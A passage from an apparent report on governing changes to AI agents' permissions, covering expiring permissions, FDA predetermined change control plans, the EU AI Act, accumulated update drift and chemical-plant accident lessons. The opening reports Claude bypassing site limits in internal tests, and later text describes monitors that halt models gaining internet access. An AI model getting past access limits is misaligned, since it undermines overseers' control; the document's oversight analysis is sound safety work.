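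On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases, some involving government websites. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This suspension is broader than the August default, which applied only to cyber evaluations.

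A suspension needs an end condition as much as an exception does, or staff who need the blocked access will press to have it back before anyone has fixed the problem. Anthropic set such a condition in April, when it froze changes to its models' training environments for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults and says it allowed each one back only after repair.

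### Permissions that lapse

An agent's permission can end with a task, on a date or when conditions change.

Task-based permissions, such as Progent's, suit one-off jobs. According to Claude Code's 2025 documentation, a user could let it edit files without asking for the rest of a session. But if the user approved a shell command and chose not to be asked again, that approval stayed with the project after the session ended. A user who only wanted to finish one job could therefore create a standing permission.

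Time limits are the easiest to enforce, and ordinary access-control products already enforce them. AWS can issue temporary credentials that last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. HashiCorp's Vault can create a database login on request and revoke it when its lease runs out. Neither was designed specifically for agents, but both can limit how long an agent's login lasts.

Expiry may not stop work already in progress. In the PostgreSQL database system, an administrator can set a date after which a login's password stops working. The system checks the password only when someone connects, so an agent that connected a minute before the deadline could keep writing to the database afterwards. To prevent this, the company would also have to close the connection.

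A permission that depends on conditions needs a fresh check at every request. Cedar, a policy language, can do this if the surrounding system supplies the facts, such as the current time or the model's version. Some AI developers also stop an agent's work when a check fails. Anthropic has a classifier that ends a test if the model unexpectedly gains internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring pauses a model's activity if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's rule is a good model for permissions because the activity stops if nobody responds.

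### Expiry conditions for the database request

The corrected policy from the earlier comparison let the agent run any migration on the test copy, and run tested migrations on production. Let c be true only while every expiry condition holds. The policy becomes

d = test ∨ (d = production ∧ t ∧ c).

When c is false, the new policy reduces to d = test, the same as the old policy. The ban therefore returns without anyone having to remember to restore it, and a solver can prove this before the company approves the change.

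A missing fact should also make c false. Cedar skips any rule it cannot evaluate, so the company should put the expiry conditions inside the rule that grants the permission. Suppose that rule permits production writes if the test copy is less than 24 hours old. If the system fails to report the copy's age, Cedar skips the rule and the agent loses the permission. If the company had instead written a general permission and a separate rule forbidding writes when the copy is too old, Cedar would skip the forbidding rule and the agent could keep writing.

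Some conditions should pause the permission rather than end it. If the head of operations had to reapprove it every time the nightly refresh failed, he would soon sign without checking.

| What happens | Effect on the permission |
|---|---|
| The test copy is more than 24 hours old | Pauses until the copy is refreshed |
| No engineer is on duty | Pauses until one is |
| The weekly test of the undo mechanism is overdue | Pauses until the test passes |
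| The undo test fails | Ends |
| A migration damages data | Ends |
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | Ends |
| 90 days pass | Ends |

Once an exception ends, the agent needs a new approval to use it again. The condition on the undo function comes from the Torrance refinery accident, where a closed valve did not necessarily seal. A setting that reads "undo: on" would be equally weak evidence that the function works, so it needs to be tested weekly.

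The 90-day limit is a judgement. At 20 migrations a week, the agent would complete about 257 in that time. If none caused damage, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the chance of damage per migration at about 1 in 86, based on the production record alone. That is too weak to justify the permission without the earlier tests, but it would give the approvers more new evidence to examine than the 20 runs they would have after one week.

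For each renewal, the requesting team should list the current conditions beside those at the original approval, much as the CSB did for Torrance after the explosion. The list should include facts that the policy does not check, such as the size of the largest table and the number of other programs that use the database. If the largest table has grown from 2 million rows to 40 million, a migration that used to lock it for ten seconds might now lock it for several minutes, even though every written condition still holds.

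The permission should also not end halfway through a migration. If the company limits each run to 20 minutes, the system can block new runs in the 20 minutes before the deadline. If a condition fails unexpectedly during a run, the agent should no longer be able to start anything new but should keep its recovery permissions, as when any other constraint is tightened.

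## Changes approved in advance

Some requests to widen an agent's permissions are predictable. If the agent does well on small tables, the database team will soon ask for larger ones. The company could decide now which test results would justify that change, and then make the change without a second full review. European regulators did something similar for the Boeing 777 when they set out how many hours each engine type had to run before the limit rose from 120 to 180 minutes. The FDA has turned the idea into a general procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

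### Why a single approval fits learning software badly

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This works for a hip implant, but software that has learned from data can lose accuracy even if the software itself doesn't change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients.

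The maker can usually fix this by retraining the software on recent data. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) argues that obsolete versions stayed in use for too long because, until recently, retraining required a new approval, which was slow and expensive. It cites a finding that only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Many of the devices were only a few years old and may not have needed one yet. Still, the approval requirement, which was meant to stop makers from releasing worse versions, was also delaying improvements.

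In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three-part plan and six worked examples from the December 2024 edition. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to persuade the FDA another way.

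### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each change the maker plans to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes, all of which the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or the software will make the change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change.

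The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. Each change has its own tests, with pass marks that the maker sets in advance. Developers must not be able to use the test data while building the new version. The tests compare the new version with the original device as well as with the latest one, because small losses could otherwise add up unnoticed.

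The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of making them all.

A plan cannot change what the device is for, and it should generally keep to the same patients and conditions. The FDA thinks it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective for new patients or conditions.

| Device | The plan covers | A new application is needed for |
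|---|---|---|
| Software that examines skin lesions | More phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |
| Ultrasound software that flags abnormalities in the shoulder | More accurate detection | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |

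In the X-ray example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. The maker still has to apply, because nobody has reviewed how it tested the new function or what could go wrong when doctors use it.

### One device from plan to update

Another of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants fewer false alarms. The easiest way to reduce them is to make the alarm less sensitive, but then it would also miss patients in danger. The plan therefore requires a significant drop in false alarms while sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

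The FDA leaves the figures blank. Suppose the original detects 90 percent of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker retrains the software and tests both versions on 1,000 episodes. The new version detects 20 that the original missed and misses 25 that the original detected, so its sensitivity is 89.5 percent. By the variance formula in Akhtyamov's gate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change extends down to a loss of 1.8 points, which is within the margin, so the new version passes. With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would extend to a loss of 3.4 points. The new version would fail despite the same measured loss, because the maker would have too little evidence to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

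If the new version passes both tests, the maker updates the instructions, tells users, records the change and releases the version without a new application. If it fails either one, the maker records the failure and does not release the version. The maker can repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

In the FDA's example, a retrained version also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to submit a new application before it can advertise the ability. A planned change also needs a new application if the maker can't test it as the plan specifies. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains the software as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

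A maker that sells a device after departing from its plan risks having the device seized. To change the plan, the maker generally has to submit the revised plan for review, preferably with the changes marked.

Makers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data had not been used in training, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

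### How many devices have a plan

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

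Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7 percent), including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers devices up to April 2026, found only 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them from 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. The FDA's database and the devices' public summaries didn't match for 9 of the 34, which may explain part of the discrepancy and apparently means outsiders can't be sure which devices have a plan.

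The radiology plans mostly cover retraining on new data, supporting more equipment and improving the algorithm. Their public summaries averaged 5 on an eight-point scale of disclosure, and at least one device scored 0. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring, or how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the software. Dabek and colleagues found that 72 percent of plans publicly reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The full plans may contain more, since the FDA lets makers withhold trade secrets, but a hospital that reads only the summary cannot tell when its software should be retrained.

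*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) praises PCCPs as the standout feature of the FDA's system because they set the boundaries of acceptable change instead of requiring a review of every modification. But they have not yet been tried on anything much like an AI agent. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI.

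### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception. A provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change is not a substantial modification if the provider defined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

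*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this record must be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the system from time to time to maintain accuracy, which could cover almost any new version. The FDA would ask which parts will change, what tests the changes must pass and what happens if they fail. A company that adopts the European exception for its agents should also give the level of detail the FDA would ask for.

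According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the duties on high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, following an amendment in 2026. The paper also notes that neither the European nor the American system explicitly requires a maker to state how often its planned retraining will produce a bad version. A company that updates its agent under a plan should keep its own count of the versions that fail.

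AI agents raise a further difficulty because they can change while running. Suppose a recruitment agent keeps notes on which applicants managers choose to interview. After six months it ranks applicants differently, although nobody has retrained it or edited its instructions. The provider has to know what changed before it can tell whether it foresaw this adaptation at the first assessment or whether the adaptation amounts to a substantial modification.

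*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. When it was written, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents that change while running.

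The EU AI Act lists recruitment agents as high-risk, but not ordinary coding agents, so the database company probably has no duty under Article 43(4). The company would still benefit from being able to trace changes. If the agent keeps notes between migrations, the company can save each version, or delete the notes after every run so that the agent always starts from the same state.

### A plan for the database agent

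Most of the FDA's plans change the software but not its purpose. The database team instead wants a wider permission for the same model, which weakens the analogy because a wider permission can amount to a new purpose. The skin-lesion example suggests a reasonable limit. The plan could allow larger tables in the same database, which are like additional phones that meet the camera specification, but not another database, which is like the heat-sensing camera. The plan should therefore cover only one purpose, running tested migrations on the customer database.

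Suppose the company first lets the agent add columns at night to tables where the worst accident would cost $1,000. The company's plan might list four later changes.

| Planned change | How far it may go | Required test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger tables | Worst loss of $10,000 | Standard test on tables of that size, including the undo |
| Daytime migrations | No lock longer than two seconds | Standard test under a copy of daytime traffic |
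| Changing a column's type | Only on tables already permitted | Standard test on such migrations, with some stopped halfway |
| A new version of the model | Back to the first permission only | Standard test |

The last row is the closest to an FDA plan. The company's expiry rules end the permission when the model changes, but under the plan the permission is already approved for the new version if it passes. The agent then has to qualify again for any broader permissions.

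#### Setting the standard test

If the worst possible loss is $10,000, the company's $100 cap on expected harm requires 300 clean runs, which the agent could do on restored copies of the database. But an agent that does damage only once in 1,000 runs would fail this test 26 percent of the time.

A test of 475 runs that allows one damaging run is better. That agent would pass it 92 percent of the time, while an agent that does damage once in 100 runs, the highest rate the cap allows, would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing. The company has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it began with 300 runs and extended the test only after a failure, an unsafe agent would get a second chance to pass.

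For the same reason, the company should follow the FDA and repeat a failed test only if the cause had nothing to do with the agent or the plan, such as a test server crash.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses medical AI updates that another AI model has selected by scoring their output. It proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update, because the FDA's guidance sets no standard for how accurate the scoring model must be. Likewise, if the database company uses a model to choose the best of several drafts of the agent's instructions, it should measure damage independently of that model, by comparing the contents of the tables after each run with what they should contain.

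#### Checking the changes together

Daytime migrations and changes to a column's type could each pass their own test and still be dangerous together. Changing a column's type can make the database lock the whole table while rewriting it. Few people would notice the lock at night, but at noon it could shut customers out. The impact assessment should identify this risk, and the plan can then prohibit the combination.

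Three permission changes can be in force in 2³ = 8 combinations, which reviewers can check one by one, but ten changes have 1,024 combinations. This is a strong practical reason to follow the FDA's advice to keep the list of pre-approved changes short.

The approvers should also write out the widest policy the plan could ever produce, M, and ask whether they would accept it if the tests came out as required. They may not get another chance to object before the agent reaches it. Each time the administrator is about to install a wider policy, N, a solver can search for

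N ∧ ¬M,

an action that the new policy allows and the plan does not. If it finds one, the change needs a full review. The solver cannot check the test results, so the administrator compares those with the plan herself. She can refuse a change whose results look wrong, but she cannot waive a test.

Several matters should always go back to the head of operations or the chief technology officer:

- access to any other database
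- deleting a table or column, which is how the agent's first bad script broke billing
- sending customer data outside the company
- restoring the permission after damage to production
- any change to the tests, the limits or the plan itself

Passing a test should not extend the 90-day expiry date. The approvers can also accept the first permission but reject the plan, much as the FDA may authorize a device once its maker withdraws an inadequate plan. The team would then have to request each wider permission separately.

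### Changes that nobody foresaw

Such a plan covers only the changes its writers thought of. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this objection to a proposal to add PCCPs to the EU's medical device law. Makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. The objection is probably stronger for agents, because people keep connecting them to new tools and giving them new kinds of work.

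One answer is that reviewers should be spending their time on the unforeseen changes anyway, and a plan frees them to do so. Suppose a company receives 40 requests a year to loosen its agents' constraints, and a full review takes 10 hours. That is 400 hours in total. A plan takes 60 hours to write and review, and each request it covers then takes 1 hour to check. If it covers 20 of the requests, the total falls to

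60 + 20 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 280 hours.

The company could spend the 120 hours it saves on the other 20 requests, giving each 16 hours instead of 10. But if the plan covers fewer than seven requests, it takes more time than it saves. Difficulty predicting changes could be one reason so few device makers have plans, though nobody has established that. Before writing a plan, a company should check how many of its past requests it could have predicted.

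This answer works for unforeseen requests, because the agent cannot use a new permission until somebody approves it, but not for unforeseen situations that arise under a permission the agent already has. Suppose a business partner's software starts reading the customer table directly. The agent then adds a column, as the plan allows, and the partner's nightly import fails. The migration had passed its test because the test copy did not include the partner's software. Even if the plan had given reviewers more time, they had no reason to look, because nobody had asked for a new permission.

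The company can turn some of these surprises into requests for review. It could keep an inventory of every program that uses the customer database, as Nannini and colleagues recommend for an agent's connections, and pause the agent's permission when an unlisted program connects. Someone would then have noticed the partner's software before the next migration. But the pause would not help if a listed program began using the table in a new way.

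## Checks after approval, accumulated changes and the record of results

An approved change can still cause an accident if somebody installs something other than what the approvers reviewed. Chemical plants guard against this with a pre-startup safety review, a check that workers have built what the approvers approved before operation resumes. OSHA requires one for every new plant, and for a modified plant if the change is large enough to alter the written safety information. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the review must confirm that:

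- construction and equipment match the design specifications
- procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place and adequate
- a modified plant has met the MOC requirements, or a new one has had a hazard study and acted on its recommendations
- the company has trained everyone who operates the process

OSHA lets the employer choose the reviewers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has a model procedure in which a team leader runs meetings and plant inspections. The team sorts unfinished items into those the company must complete before start-up and those that can wait.

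### A review on paper at Geismar

The Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, makes ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns drew heat from two reboilers, heat exchangers in which hot water boils liquid propane. The reboilers originally ran together, and a relief valve on top of the column protected them. In 2001 Williams fitted valves around each reboiler so that workers could clean one while the other ran. Closing a reboiler's valves also cut it off from the relief valve.

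According to the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), the pre-startup safety review took place on 1 February 2001. The MOC review began on 2 March, when the plant was already running again, so the safety review could not have confirmed that the company had met the MOC requirements. Managers approved the safety review's 21-question form even though the reviewers had left blank the questions about a hazard study, operator training and a clear path to the relief valves. The reviewers had also answered "yes" to the question of whether procedures existed for the new equipment, but the only procedure was a general one from 1996, written for reboilers with the opposite arrangement of water and propane.

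In 2006 a hazard study team noticed the danger and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Somebody locked one open on the working reboiler only, and in 2010 the company marked the task complete. The next study team, in 2011, relied on that entry and recorded both reboilers as protected without inspecting them. In 2012 the employee who kept the drawings noticed that the list of locked valves covered only the working reboiler and added a note to the drawing to match. This made the paperwork more accurate, but the spare reboiler still had no protection.

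By 13 June 2013 the spare reboiler had stood idle for 16 months, and liquid propane had entered it unnoticed. A supervisor investigating a drop in water flow apparently opened the reboiler's hot-water valves. The trapped propane expanded, and about three minutes later the reboiler exploded. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries. Anyone standing beside the reboiler and tracing its pipes could have seen that its valves were closed and that it had no relief valve of its own.

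Pressure to produce can also turn these checks into a formality. The CSB found that before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, supervisors knew a level sensor was faulty but signed off equipment checks that no one had done. At Bayer's pesticide plant in West Virginia in 2008, staff started up before finishing the pre-startup safety review, the equipment checks or the computer calibration. The CSB blamed pressure to resume production.

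### Checking the agent that will actually run

A similar review for the database agent would examine the live system instead of the request.

| What to confirm | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent is the version that passed the tests | Compare its model, instructions, tools and policy with the copies saved during testing |
| The permission has the approved limits | Use the agent's own login to try one write that should succeed and several that should fail |
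| Staff know about the change | Ask an engineer on night duty what the agent may now do |
| The manual is up to date | Have that engineer follow it to withdraw the permission |
| Monitoring works | Hold a lock for too long on an unused table and see whether the alert arrives |
| The company can go back | Stop a migration halfway on a copy of production, then undo it |

The second check can find faults that a solver would miss. The solver may have proved that the written policy allows only the customer database, but the administrator could have added the agent's login to an existing group that can also write to payroll. To test this safely, the company can create an empty table in each database and try to write to it using the agent's login.

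The administrator installs the permission, so somebody else should do the review. Some items, such as updating a diagram, can wait, but each needs an owner and a due date. At Geismar, the drawings still lacked the new valves when a team studied the plant's hazards later in 2001.

### Monitoring and a way back

A permission that passes this review could still start with a small share of the work. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes such a trial for agents that suggest changes to themselves, but it would also suit changes that people propose. The company freezes the new version, tests it, and runs it within narrow limits. It writes down in advance what will end the trial and who may end it. The agent must not change itself during the trial, because the version running would no longer be the one that passed the tests. For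 an agent that edits records, Lonkar suggests a shadow run or approval of each action may be safer than a live trial. The proposal has not been tried on a real agent.

Lonkar also wants companies to rehearse rolling back to the previous version. Restoring the old instructions may not be enough if the agent's memory or tools have changed since, so the company needs saved copies of those as well. Rollback also can't undo actions the new version has already taken outside the system, so the company should identify such actions before allowing them.

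The database company can withdraw the permission quickly, but undoing a migration can become harder every day. Suppose the agent changes a telephone column from numbers to text. The undo works an hour later, but after three days customers have entered numbers such as "555 0100 ext. 12", which the old column cannot hold. The company should therefore test the undo after adding realistic new data, and decide how long after a migration it can rely on the undo.

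The company also has to choose what to monitor. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a simulated medical model whose ability to rank patients by risk stayed steady for a year, but from the fourth month the average gap between its stated probabilities and the true ones grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. Chakraborty constructed the example to make this point, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It illustrates why the company should track the measures that the approval relied on, such as lock times and failed undos, as well as the share of migrations that finish.

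Even a thorough test goes out of date. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimated that, about five weeks after a firm last evaluated one deployed agent, the firm's uncertainty about the agent would match the largest change it had seen from an update. The 95 percent interval was 1 to 21 weeks. An agent with fixed, dated versions would probably drift more slowly. The database permission lasts 90 days, or about 13 weeks, so it would be sensible to rerun a short set of tests each month until the company knows how stable its agent is.

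### How small losses add up

If each check compares an agent only with the version before it, the agent can get steadily worse and still pass every check. Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep. As *A victim of its own progress* explains, one trial may show that drug B is not much worse than drug A, and another that drug C is not much worse than B, without anyone comparing C with A.

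A device's purpose can drift in the same way. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces a test for the origin of a tumour, cleared in 2008, back to software for diagnosing autoimmune disease and from there to a kit that screened people for illicit drugs. The three products shared a computer program that compared samples with a database.

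Suppose the database agent recovers safely from 98 percent of interrupted migrations, and the company accepts any change that lowers that rate by no more than one percentage point. Ten successive changes are proposed, each of which would lower it by exactly one point. If the company compares each version with the previous one, it approves all ten and the recovery rate falls to 88 percent, which means six times as many failures. If it compares each version with the original, it approves the first change and refuses the other nine, so the rate falls only to 97 percent.

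Limits can also loosen substantially through a series of changes that each look minor. Ten increases of 10 percent raise a $100 cap on expected harm to $259. Akhtyamov's gate for the simulated lender has the same weakness if it compares each harness only with the previous one, since ten changes that each make 0.5 percent of the correct cases incorrect could together do so for nearly 5 percent.

### Six policies for approving updates

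Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated what happens when a manufacturer can keep proposing updates under a rule set in advance. At each time step the manufacturer proposes a new version, which may be better or worse. The approval policy judges it on sensitivity and on specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Writing m(f) for either measure of version f, a new version f′ is an acceptable replacement for f if

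m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on both measures, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one.

The researchers set the margin ε at 5 percentage points. A margin lets a manufacturer give up a little specificity for a large gain in sensitivity, but it also allows performance to decline over two updates. If the first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity, each is acceptable under the formula, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

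Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- **Blind** approves everything.
- **Fixed** keeps the first version for good.
- **Reset** compares each new version with the last approved one.
- **Baseline** compares it with the original.
- **BAC** ("bad approval count") compares it with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.
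- **BABR** ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") makes the same comparisons, but lets the manufacturer earn a larger allowance for errors by proving real improvements.

Reset and Baseline each allow a 5 percent chance of error in every test. If a manufacturer proposes ten updates that are all slightly too bad to accept, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

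In one simulation, the updates slowly got worse through the alternating method just described. In another, they improved for 15 steps, then alternated between declining and improving. The table gives the final version's average sensitivity over 50 runs; specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Updates that slowly get worse | Updates that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
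| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Under Reset, the manufacturer got about nine bad updates approved, and the device lost seven points of sensitivity. Baseline prevented that decline but did poorly in the second simulation, because it still compared new versions only with the original after the device had improved well beyond it. The device ended about five points below its level under Reset. The two policies that compared each update with every approved version did well in both simulations.

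The same applies to the database agent. If its recovery rate improves from 98 to 99.5 percent, a comparison with the original would still allow a later version to fall to 97 percent. Also comparing new versions with the best approved one would raise that minimum to 98.5 percent. The FDA's two comparisons for PCCPs, with the original and the latest version, provide part of this protection.

Strict policies also make patients wait longer for better devices. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained its model on a growing set of data, and nearly every version was better than the last. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95 percent. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2 percent under Blind and 82.5 percent under BAC, because BAC waited for more evidence.

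BAC also failed when conditions kept changing which version was better. It approved versions that looked good for a while, and sensitivity ended at 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for a device that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) presents policies for such conditions. Feng and colleagues also suggest that experts could examine the device thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy approve the updates in between.

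### Changing the baseline

A company cannot keep its original baseline forever. The database may change so much that the first set of tests no longer resembles the agent's work. Lonkar's answer is to test each new baseline against the one it replaces and add up the losses allowed along the way. If a version may be at most ε worse than the current baseline, and each replacement of the baseline may lose at most ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, then the total loss since the first baseline is at most

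ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …

If the margin is one point and three replacements each allow another half point, the agent could be up to 2.5 points worse than at the start. This sum is valid only if the measure and the kinds of task stay the same and every test gave the right answer. To keep the overall chance of a wrong answer at 5 percent, Lonkar's method makes each test stricter than the last. With two measures per update, the tenth update needs about twice as many test cases as the first.

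The scoring also has to be accurate. In Lonkar's simulation, an automatic evaluator overrated every update by 0.25 on the main measure. A gate that relied on its scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten updates. This follows almost directly from the set-up, since a harmful update with a true effect of −0.10 appeared to gain 0.15. When the gate first checked the evaluator against a more reliable one, it accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 test cases for each measure it approved only 66 percent of the good ones. The rejection of good updates is a more informative result than the first gate's failures.

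### Ten updates in a row

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, tested accumulated changes on simple programs that move through small grid worlds. In one world, the program has to reach a goal without disturbing sushi on a conveyor belt. The program earned 50 points in five steps after each of four different updates, but it displaced the sushi after two of them, so a check based only on points and steps can't distinguish the safe updates from the harmful ones.

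DoppelVet looks for an alternative update that gets the same result through different behaviour. A language model then compares recordings of the two and judges whether the proposed update is riskier. The researchers put each of 464 programs through ten rounds of updates, with monitoring and rollback switched off.

| Approval check | Accepted a harmful update | Got worse at some point | Was worse at the end |
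|---|---|---|---|
| Task results only | 47.4% | 30.4% | 7.8% |
| A model judging each update alone | 19.4% | 10.8% | 4.7% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

When the check used only task results, about three-quarters of the programs that got worse had recovered by the tenth round. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed these temporary declines, although a real agent could have done damage before it recovered. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise advises examining the intermediate versions.

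The improvement was much smaller on more realistic work. In 176 simulated customer-service conversations, agents with memories chosen by DoppelVet broke a rule 34 times, compared with 40 for the original check, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

A company can look for gradual changes in behaviour with less work by running the old and new versions of an agent on the same saved requests. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests on which two versions make a different decision, such as acting instead of asking a person. If the versions differ on 12 of 1,000 requests, someone can read those 12. The company should also compare the new version with the first approved one, since ten updates that each change a few decisions may add up to a very different agent. The share doesn't capture cases where both versions decide to run a migration but the new one writes a riskier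 script.

### Small changes that nobody reviewed together

Changes can also combine to cause harm even when none of them lowers a measured score. In the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), the French accident bureau BARPI describes a petrol tank whose roof floated on the liquid. In the 1990s the operator added two valves to the roof, with parts that reached lower than the roof's legs. The operator also fitted devices that closed the roof's drain automatically, but nobody recalculated how much rain the drain could carry away. During exceptional rain in 2014, water collected on the roof and bent it. One of the added valves touched the bottom of the tank and was pushed open, petrol flowed onto the roof, and the roof sank.

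Comparing each version with the last would not have caught this, because the tank worked normally until the rain came. Somebody had to consider the changes together. Partly for this reason, OSHA requires plants to update their hazard studies at least every five years, but the team at Geismar used incorrect records for its update.

The database company could do such a review whenever the permission comes up for renewal. A solver can list everything the current policy allows that the first one did not, including permissions that different managers approved. The reviewers would then check the list against the live system and ask which permissions could cause harm together.

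### Normalization of deviance

People's standards can slip, just as an agent's performance can. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA and called it the normalization of deviance. After several space shuttle flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design did not allow. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made the next case look more normal. In January 1986 a seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules but gradually changed what they counted as an acceptable risk.

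At the Bayer plant, operators had long bypassed safety interlocks because a heater was too weak to reach the required temperature, and CSB found that managers and engineers knew. In the database company, a migration might hold a lock for three seconds when the limit is two, and nobody complains. If the engineer on duty then raises the alert threshold to three seconds to silence it, the next alert will come only when a lock lasts longer than that. The company should investigate every breach of a written limit, even a harmless one, and treat raising an alert threshold as a relaxation that needs approval.

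### Whether the procedures work

Much evidence shows that changes cause accidents, but much less shows that reviewing changes prevents accidents. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports 3,140 recalls of medical devices from 1992 to 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those, or 79 percent, the manufacturer had introduced the fault while changing the software after its first release. These figures are a good reason to test changes carefully, but they do not show how risky each change was, because the FDA did not report how many changes caused no trouble. They also do not show how many faults the manufacturers' reviews had caught.

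Collections of chemical accidents have the same limitation. BARPI describes many accidents that followed a badly managed change but gives no rate. Even the share of accidents that followed such a change would be hard to interpret. Suppose 40 of 100 accidents followed a change that nobody had properly reviewed. If companies also fail to properly review 40 percent of the changes that end well, the figure is no evidence that review helps. If they fail to properly review only 5 percent of those changes, the figure suggests that unreviewed changes are much more dangerous, though possibly for another reason, such as being made at night in a hurry.

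Comparing companies has similar problems. Thomas (2012), a systematic review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found some studies in which organizations with certified safety management systems had significantly fewer accidents, but good evidence was limited and the studies disagreed about which parts of the systems mattered most. Companies that seek certification may also have better equipment and more careful managers, so they might have had fewer accidents anyway. A company can also have every procedure on paper without using it. Williams, for example, had an MOC review, a pre-startup safety review and three hazard studies on file for its reboilers.

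The case for MOC therefore rests mostly on individual accidents in which a competent review would probably have found the fault. These accidents are reasonable evidence that review can work, but a company can't use them to determine how many accidents a given procedure will prevent or whether it is worth the cost.

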